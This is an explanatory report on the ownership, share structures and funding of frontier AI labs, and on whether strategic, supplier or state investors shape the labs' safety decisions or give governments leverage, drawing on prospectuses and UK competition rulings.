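# How the identity of frontier AI labs' investors affects safety incentives and state leverage

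## Who owns the frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Mistral, in Paris, is far smaller but is the best-known European company trying to build such models.

Most of these labs rely on outside investors, many of which are strategic investors, meaning they also have other business with the labs. Nvidia sells them chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent them computers, resell their models and sell AI models of their own. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for potential shareholders that these three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly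 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Government-owned funds from the Gulf and Singapore also hold shares in the labs.

People disagree about whether it matters who invests in a frontier AI lab. Investors' identity could change the lab's safety incentives, meaning the pressures for or against delaying, restricting or securing a model because of its risks. It could also give a government leverage, meaning the ability to change what the lab does by granting or withholding money, chips, contracts or permission.

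### Why the labs need outside money

Nearly all the money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for customers. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, it said it needed compute, distribution and capital to meet demand (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The capital is largely for buying compute.

A lab has to order this computing capacity well before it can use it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). At that rate, a year's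 revenue would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the commitments due, and the company also has to pay its staff. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, so this comparison is too pessimistic, but a company in that position still wants large cash reserves. OpenAI's position looks similar. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a report of more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments, against revenue running at about $50 billion a year.

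Anthropic, at least, has kept most of the money investors have given it. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. The outside money mostly backs commitments to suppliers. This reduces the next investor's leverage, because a lab with $131 billion in the bank can turn down an investment more easily than one that needs it to pay its staff.

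Google DeepMind needs no outside investors at all. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns it and pays for its compute.

### Shares, notes and public benefit corporations

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. The company does not owe shareholders their money back. They gain if it pays out profits, or if someone later buys their shares for more than they paid. An ordinary share also carries a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive.

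A company can sell equity without giving investors votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, its Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class N shares, held mostly by strategic partners, carry none except where the law requires it. The two classes are otherwise identical, except that Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. So Amazon cannot vote its Anthropic shares, but an unaffiliated buyer of those shares generally could. Either way, the founders and a trust, which have their own special shares, control the board. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a single type of stock for all holders, with the power to appoint directors reserved to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

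A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Lenders have a claim ahead of shareholders if the company fails, and can convert to share in the gain if it does well. Notes also make it harder to measure how much of a company an investor owns. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when Anthropic went public, but Lichtenberg points out that this figure excludes part of Amazon's notes, which can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon chose not to waive that cap. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%.

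The OpenAI Foundation has a warrant, a right to receive shares in future at a set price, that brings it more equity if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of the $140.2 billion in equity it already held.

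Both Anthropic and the for-profit OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary American company work mainly for the shareholders' financial interest, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that interest against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. This structure legally allows directors to give up profit for safety but does little to force them to, because Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests.

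### What each kind of investor earns

Venture capital firms, mutual funds and hedge funds earn only from the share price. Examples include Sequoia, Fidelity and Thrive Capital. They lose money if a model is delayed and a rival pulls ahead, or if a safety disaster wrecks the company's value.

A chip maker that invests in an AI lab earns from both its shares and its chip sales. Nvidia is the largest example. AMD's deal with Anthropic links the two directly. According to Zinner, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in steps, as delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. Micron and TSMC are less closely tied to any one lab, since they make memory and chips for the whole industry and gain when anyone builds more data centres.

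A cloud provider can also earn rent on its computers and a fee each time a customer buys the lab's model through the provider's marketplace. The rent can be large. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter ending September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft's profit from this is smaller because it has to build and power the data centres. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

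These companies may care as much about being shareholders as about being suppliers. Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic by the flotation, when its stake was worth about $161 billion. That paper gain of about $143 billion is larger than the $110 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon over the following ten years. A cloud provider in this position has strong reasons to care about Anthropic's share price, as any fund does, as well as about its revenue from Anthropic.

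A sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a state, profits when a lab's share price rises, as other shareholders do. Its government may also want other benefits, such as access to advanced chips, data centres on its own soil or a chance to put its views to the company. MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek and GIC have all invested in frontier labs. It is hard to tell from outside which of them want anything beyond a financial return.

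SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, doesn't fit any of these types well. It invests for capital gains, as a fund does, but it is also a partner in OpenAI's data centres and has made a concentrated bet. When technology shares fell on 20 November 2026, SoftBank's own shares fell as much as 16.58%, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026).

### The funding rounds

A funding round is a sale of new shares at one agreed price. That price implies a value for the whole company, either before the new money goes in (pre-money) or after (post-money). Dividing an investment by the post-money value gives the stake it buys.

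OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a post-money valuation of $157 billion and $40 billion in March 2025 at $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). It announced its next round on 27 February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion, after Microsoft, MGX, Temasek and many financial funds had joined (OpenAI, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported on 7 November that the company had raised $11 billion in its latest round against a target of up to $30 billion, and had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX took part.

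In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G round, with GIC as a lead investor and MGX as a co-lead. Google committed up to $40 billion in April, of which $30 billion depended on milestones (Fortune, 2026). On 28 May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. It then went public in a sale that closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price.

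Headline totals overstate how much money is both new and certain. Of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). SoftBank paid its $30 billion in three equal parts, in April, July and October, and funded the last with a bond sale, according to the Chinese news site 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). By Zinner's count, Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the $26.0 billion in Anthropic's private sale.

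### The holders

Anthropic's prospectus discloses its largest stakes. OpenAI's current stakes have to be estimated, because the most recent full public split seems to be from its October 2025 reorganisation, which gave the Foundation 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The 2026 rounds diluted all of them. OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion when the company was worth $730 billion before new money, which is just under 25%. The same stake is about 21% of the $852 billion post-money valuation. Similar arithmetic leaves Microsoft with 22 or 23%, plus whatever it bought in the March round. These estimates assume that Amazon eventually pays in full.

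xAI announced a $20 billion round in January 2026 with investors including Nvidia, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares when SpaceX and xAI merged a month later. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced in September 2025 that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11%. Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also took part in that round.

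| Lab | Holder | Stake | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | November 2026 | Disclosed in prospectus |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4%, non-voting | November 2026 | Disclosed in prospectus |
| Anthropic | Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Non-voting shares, no percentage | November 2026 | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, GIC, Temasek | No percentage | February 2026 | Disclosed by Anthropic |
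| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26%; about 21% after the 2026 rounds | October 2025; March 2026 | Disclosed; estimate |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Roughly 27%; 22–23% after the 2026 rounds | October 2025; March 2026 | Disclosed; estimate |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | November 2026 | Disclosed by SoftBank |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 6% if it pays all $50 billion | March 2026 | Estimate |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 3.5% | March 2026 | Estimate |
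| OpenAI | MGX | No percentage | March 2026; November 2026 | Disclosed; reported only |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Largest holder | February 2026 | General knowledge |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Nvidia, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | No percentage | January 2026 | Disclosed by xAI, before the merger |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 100% | Current | Disclosed |
| Mistral | ASML | About 11% | September 2025 | Disclosed by ASML |

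The Anthropic percentages are based on the stock outstanding before the underwriters (the banks that ran the sale) exercised their option to buy extra shares. Counting those shares lowers each figure by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and MGX each hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic named MGX as a co-lead of its February 2026 round, and Forge Global, a platform for trading shares in private companies, also lists MGX among the investors. Many financial funds have invested in both labs, including Sequoia, Fidelity, Blackstone and Dragoneer. This overlap makes it hard to attribute differences between the two labs to who invested in them. The size and terms of the stakes differ much more than the investors do.

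Alphabet owns one frontier lab outright and more than an eighth of another, and it also rents cloud computing to OpenAI.

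## Three views of how much investors matter

There are three main views of how these holdings affect a lab. On the influence view, investors change how a lab behaves because they want things from it besides a return and have ways of getting them. On the insulation view, founders and competitors determine what a lab does, and it would behave much the same whoever its investors were. On the dependence view, labs do yield to outsiders, but only because they need chips, contracts and permission, and they would yield just as much if they had never sold a share.

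Most people who argue about investors' stakes in AI labs care mainly about competition law or national security. Applying their arguments to safety takes an extra step, which is often the weakest part of the reasoning.

### The influence view

The most prominent critic of the cloud companies' stakes is probably Lina Khan, who until January 2025 chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator. In January 2024 she opened an inquiry and ordered five companies to provide information on their deals. She wanted to know whether the ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (Fortune, 2024). According to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024), she was looking for investments that came with a required cloud spend, a board seat or exclusivity.

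A year later, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies also build their own AI models. The staff warned that the deals could affect other firms' access to computing and engineers, and could make it more expensive for a lab to change supplier. They also found that the deals gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not have. They took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, the report found that Microsoft and Amazon had in effect tied their investments to the labs' spending on their clouds.

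Khan still holds this view. As Anthropic went public in November 2026, she told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports.

Khan's complaint is about competition, and extending it to safety requires roughly the following argument. A company that rents computers to a lab earns more when the lab trains bigger models and serves more customers, so it would rather the lab moved fast. If the company also builds rival models, it wants to learn how the lab's models work. A rival that catches up this way shortens the lab's lead, and a lead lets a lab spend longer testing a model before release. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that investors get what they want.

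State-owned investors raise a different worry. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, and that the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Biddle (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for The Intercept, that Abu Dhabi, a "repressive and authoritarian monarchy", owns a slice of the company, and that Anthropic seldom acknowledges this. Anthropic has, however, publicly named MGX, Abu Dhabi's investment company, as an investor. Biddle accuses Anthropic of double standards, but the influence view would need evidence that the investment affects Anthropic's decisions, such as Abu Dhabi gaining a say in which governments can buy Claude.

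Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that investors matter for military reasons. Frontier models already play a part in intelligence analysis, logistics and targeting in the Iran war, so Rostoum thinks it matters who governs, and therefore who finances, the companies that make them. By Rostoum's count, foreign governments made $5.3 trillion of the $10.5 trillion in investment pledges that the US has received since 2025, including $1.4 trillion from the United Arab Emirates. State money can also reach a company through private equity firms, which do not have to disclose their investors.

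These figures don't show how much of any lab a foreign state owns, because the pledges are for things like chip factories, energy and cloud computing, and some may never materialise. Rostoum also concedes that the law may bar companies from sharing controlled technology with overseas investors. The main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Rostoum does not suggest that a foreign investor was involved.

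Some people want to use ownership to improve how labs behave. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, see public stakes in AI companies as a way to give voters a say over the technology. According to the institute's *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures*, Senator Bernie Sanders, California governor Gavin Newsom and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman have suggested such stakes. Wilkins and Tucker complain that voters "do not get to elect OpenAI's board", but ordinary shareholders don't either, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. If the government bought ordinary OpenAI stock, it would get a share of the profits but no say unless it negotiated for one.

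### The insulation view

The simplest argument that labs are insulated from their investors is that the big investors can't vote anyone out. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven founders keep control through one special share, held by a company they set up. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes.

This makes the founders' motives very important. At the stock market debut, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026) contrasts this with the view of critics who expect going public to test that commitment. If the insulation view is right, those critics should worry less about the new shareholders and more about whether Amodei means it, since the structure shields the company from cautious investors as well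 as impatient ones.

The technology industry makes a similar argument about passive stakes. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, told the UK's competition authority that Amazon's deal would not let it steer Anthropic, because Amazon was taking a minority stake without exclusivity and Anthropic would remain a separate company. CCIA is not neutral, but the authority also describes the terms as non-exclusive in its own account of the deal.

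Non-exclusive deals also let a lab play investors off against each other. Amazon presumably wants customers to buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Google wants them to use Google's, so neither can easily get exclusive rights to sell it. But investors' influence only cancels out where they want different things, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all earn more when labs buy more compute. If suppliers do push labs to move faster, adding another supplier as a shareholder won't reduce that pressure.

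Competition between labs may matter more than any investor. A lab that holds back a model risks losing customers to its rivals whether Amazon or a pension fund owns its shares. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models weeks before Anthropic filed to go public. Investors who stood to gain a lot from fast progress did not stop him, although the essay could have hurt the share sale. It is harder to tell whether they would let Anthropic slow down alone. If it doesn't, outsiders will struggle to tell whether investors or rivals were the reason.

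Supplier finance can look equally harmless. Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, which then buys Nvidia's chips. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), asks whether this is round-tripping or vendor finance. In round-tripping, two companies secretly buy from each other to make their revenues look bigger, which is illegal. In vendor finance, an ordinary practice, a seller funds its own customer, as when a car maker lends to car buyers. OpenAI uses the chips it buys, so vendor finance seems the better description.

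This answers one of the two fears Smith discusses, that the deals trick investors into overvaluing companies. The other is that they tie the fortunes of all the AI companies together. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper that proposes a crackdown on circular equity financing, is also about financial risk. A safety argument against supplier finance would have to be different. Even an honest vendor deal might leave a lab with more compute to pay for than it would otherwise have ordered, and so less room to delay a release.

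### The UK competition decisions

Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which read the companies' internal documents in two of the three cases below. It closed all three without action, but for different reasons, only one of which directly supports the insulation view.

UK merger law has three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it has outright legal control. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches one of these levels or moves up to a higher one, provided the deal also meets a size test. At the time of these cases, the test required the target to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together to supply about a quarter of some product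 or service in the UK.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it closed the case because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small to meet the thresholds for a merger review. Amazon had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and, according to UKTN (2024), to hear first about a change of control. The CMA said that such consultation rights could contribute to material influence. Anthropic's revenue is now so much larger that the same deal would almost certainly pass the turnover test today.

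The best official support for the insulation view is the CMA's decision in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), which found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares, no right to a board seat, and non-exclusive compute and distribution deals. It also had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, had ever worked at Google.

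That finding is two years old, and the relationship has grown much larger since. Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the flotation and added about $10 billion during it, and most of this money came after the CMA's decision. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the computers. The case also shows that outsiders can easily miss an investor's rights. Google's consultation rights were in a private side letter from October 2022, which the CMA learned of only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon.

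OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and four days later he was set to return as chief executive. In between, Microsoft hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. The CMA then examined whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI and published its findings in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Staff organised the petition in which a large majority threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft's role in choosing it was not decisive. Still, the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

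This is probably the strongest example for the influence view. The board's job was to hold OpenAI to its mission, and an investor with no vote and no board seat helped overturn the board's decision within days. But Microsoft did this by offering jobs, and a rich company with no OpenAI shares could have done the same. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology probably made its offer more attractive than anyone else's, but that licence was a commercial right, not a shareholder's right.

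Microsoft also had much more everyday influence over OpenAI than its formal rights gave it. It had invested over $13 billion, yet its vetoes were generally limited to typical protections for a financial investor. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024, it instead described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs. The CMA's published text doesn't name the inputs, but it refers to OpenAI's examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers". Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

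The unredacted examples are commercial. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI's deal with Apple. None of the published examples is about testing, security or the timing of a release for safety reasons. The CMA wasn't looking for such examples, and it removed a lot of text at the companies' request, so their absence is only weak evidence that Microsoft didn't influence OpenAI's safety decisions.

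The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but no de facto control. It had no jurisdiction because too much time had passed for it to review the influence Microsoft gained in 2019. In *Open and shut?*, the law firm Macfarlanes thinks that examples of OpenAI acting against Microsoft's interests were important evidence. The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2024). The campaign group Foxglove said the UK decision showed a "defanged" regulator, and pointed to government pressure on regulators to help economic growth (Law Society of Ireland, *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*). That complaint may be fair, but it is about whether the CMA should have acted. The finding of strong influence short of control gives little support to either Microsoft or its critics.

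### The dependence view

Nobody seems to argue the pure version of this view, that shares make no difference at all. But the CMA came close to the central idea in its Amazon decision. It said that a company that supplies compute to a lab or distributes its models can gain material influence, even without owning shares, if the lab comes to depend on it.

Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI is the best example. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, and the CMA found that this gave it "a means to exert significant pressure". In January 2025 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, although Microsoft kept exclusivity over the service through which developers use OpenAI's models. The CMA cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft as a particular reason for finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.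 Microsoft's leverage fell because the supply contract changed, even though the company had kept its whole stake and invested more a few months earlier.

This isn't a clean experiment, because OpenAI had also found new investors and enlarged its board. But the new investors helped by making OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's money, which also fits the dependence view.

OpenAI seems to have seen the cloud contract as the problem. According to ProMarket, it threatened antitrust action over cloud spending requirements it considered too restrictive. Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", Lichtenberg reports. Amazon could put those needs ahead of Anthropic's even if it sold all its Anthropic shares.

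Governments are a clearer example of this, since they can press a lab without owning any of it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models (Rostoum, CEPA). On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic pitched its flotation to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives in a widening inquiry into AI safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A government that penalises a lab for its safety limits makes those limits harder to keep, much as an impatient shareholder would.

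Governments can also make labs dependent on them by helping them. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy group critical of the large AI companies, thinks the US government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". If Kak is right, labs have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

The main objection is that shares and contracts usually come together. If Amazon's investment persuades a lab to use Amazon's cloud, then the investment causes the dependence, and saying that only the contract matters is misleading. An investment can also bring consultation rights that an ordinary supplier wouldn't get. On the other hand, owning shares may make a supplier less willing to cut a lab off. Amazon would lose a great deal on its Anthropic stake if it withheld chips from the company. A supplier with no shares would have less to lose,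 which suggests that selling shares to suppliers could sometimes make a lab less vulnerable to them.

### Where the views disagree

The three views give different answers to six questions.

| Question | Influence view | Insulation view | Dependence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can investors require? | Side letters and funding conditions affect products, spending or release, even without votes | Little beyond the usual protections for a minority investor | The terms that matter are in supply contracts, and suppliers without shares get them too |
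| What can they see? | Investors learn plans and technical details that help their own competing models | Mostly accounts and other routine information | Cloud providers see a lot because they host and resell the models |
| Does supplier finance raise the cost of delay? | Yes, because it leads labs to commit to more compute than they otherwise would | No more than other funding does, because rivals set the pace | Large compute commitments raise it, whoever provides the money |
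| Can a foreign state use a stake? | Yes, to gain access or soften a lab's policies | No, it gets only a financial return | Only if the state also offers something the lab needs, such as power, sites or contracts |
| Does foreign investment review prevent this? | Not reliably, because small passive stakes get through | There is little for it to prevent | It misses the problem if it looks at shares and ignores contracts |
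| Does conduct follow the investor mix? | Yes, labs with more supplier or state money release faster or protect less | No, differences follow founders and competitive position | Conduct follows compute commitments and reliance on governments |

The influence and dependence views are hard to tell apart when the same company is both shareholder and supplier, as Amazon is. It is easier to test them on investors that supply nothing and suppliers that own little or nothing. GIC and Temasek, the Singaporean state investors, hold Anthropic shares but do not sell it chips, so if they can get concessions, shares matter on their own. Oracle agreed to a $300 billion deal to build data centres for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg reporting that Smith quotes, and it is not among OpenAI's main known shareholders. If Oracle has as much influence over OpenAI as Microsoft does, that influence probably comes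 mostly from the contract.

Timing could also help distinguish the views. If a lab's behaviour changes after an investor buys in but before any supply deal, that favours the influence view. Microsoft's leverage fell when the supply terms changed, which points towards dependence.

The insulation view is harder to test because it predicts that investors will have little influence, and private pressure that works leaves few traces. A lab acting against a large investor's interests is some evidence for the view. That evidence would be much stronger if the decision were about safety and cost the investor a substantial amount of money, for example if a lab delayed a major model while its cloud provider had computers ready to run it.

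## Votes, board seats and conditions on funding

An investor that wants a lab to release a model sooner can try to outvote management, replace directors or withhold money. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft cannot appoint a director at OpenAI. Investors have more leverage when they have promised money but not yet paid it, though companies keep the most important terms of those promises secret.

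### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic has five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
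| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders. New Class A shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1% of that vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic warned buyers that they generally could not affect the outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

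Anthropic's seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. This implies that together they own roughly 10% of the company, since the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund are about 5%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Founders who gave away most of their equity would gain less from a rising share price, so they would have less financial reason to hurry a release. They would also lose less from a bad decision.

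Founder control is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's trust is more unusual. It picks a majority of the company's board, and the founders' share normally decides the other seats (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees choose directors and give advice, but they do not run the company or set its strategy. The directors supervise the executives, who decide how and when to release Claude.

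The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no equity in the company.

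Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was originally designed to elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Investors could therefore lose the power to choose most of the board sooner by putting in more money.

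Amazon and Google could try to get votes indirectly by selling their shares to an unaffiliated buyer who had the same aims and could vote them. But that buyer's votes would count only within the 49.9%. Delaware law also gives a non-voting class a vote on charter changes that would specifically harm that class. Amazon and Google could use this to protect their own shares, but not to change a release date.

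Amazon invested its first $8.0 billion in Anthropic, from 2023 to 2025, through convertible notes that turn into non-voting preferred stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Converting more of them would therefore give Amazon no more say in general votes. The 12% cap on conversion mainly affects how much of Amazon's position is shares and how much is still debt. Since Amazon could have waived the cap, it doesn't protect Anthropic from Amazon.

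### Ways around the founders and the trust

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F share, they lose control of the vote, and the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count for it. The Class A shareholders then in effect decide the outcome, and mutual funds and hedge funds would have more influence than Amazon or Google.

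The founders can also lose control by leaving. Their Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their holding company. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep choosing most of the board.

Until then, according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Anthropic's 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

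This arrangement protects some safety decisions better than others. Amazon couldn't use votes to stop the founders from holding back a model. If the trust's directors wanted to hold one back and the founders objected, the founders couldn't remove those directors themselves, but with enough support from staff they could probably get the model released. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most companies' employees do, but many of them also own shares.

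Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds seem to support this, since none of the four is an AI safety researcher. They may be good at noticing when executives are hiding something, but less good at judging whether a model is safe to release.

Control over votes lets Anthropic's founders safely ignore Amazon's opinion at a shareholder meeting, but it also does nothing to remove the pressure they feel from competitors such as OpenAI. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it would not slow frontier development on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI.

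### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI company and can remove them. In October 2025, a recapitalisation turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California at the time, the company's directors must, on questions of safety and security, consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

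On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's, in which directors balance safety against profit. Its main weakness is that most members of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the recapitalisation took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves.

In the recapitalisation, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and agreed to let OpenAI develop products jointly with other companies, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to GeekWire. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

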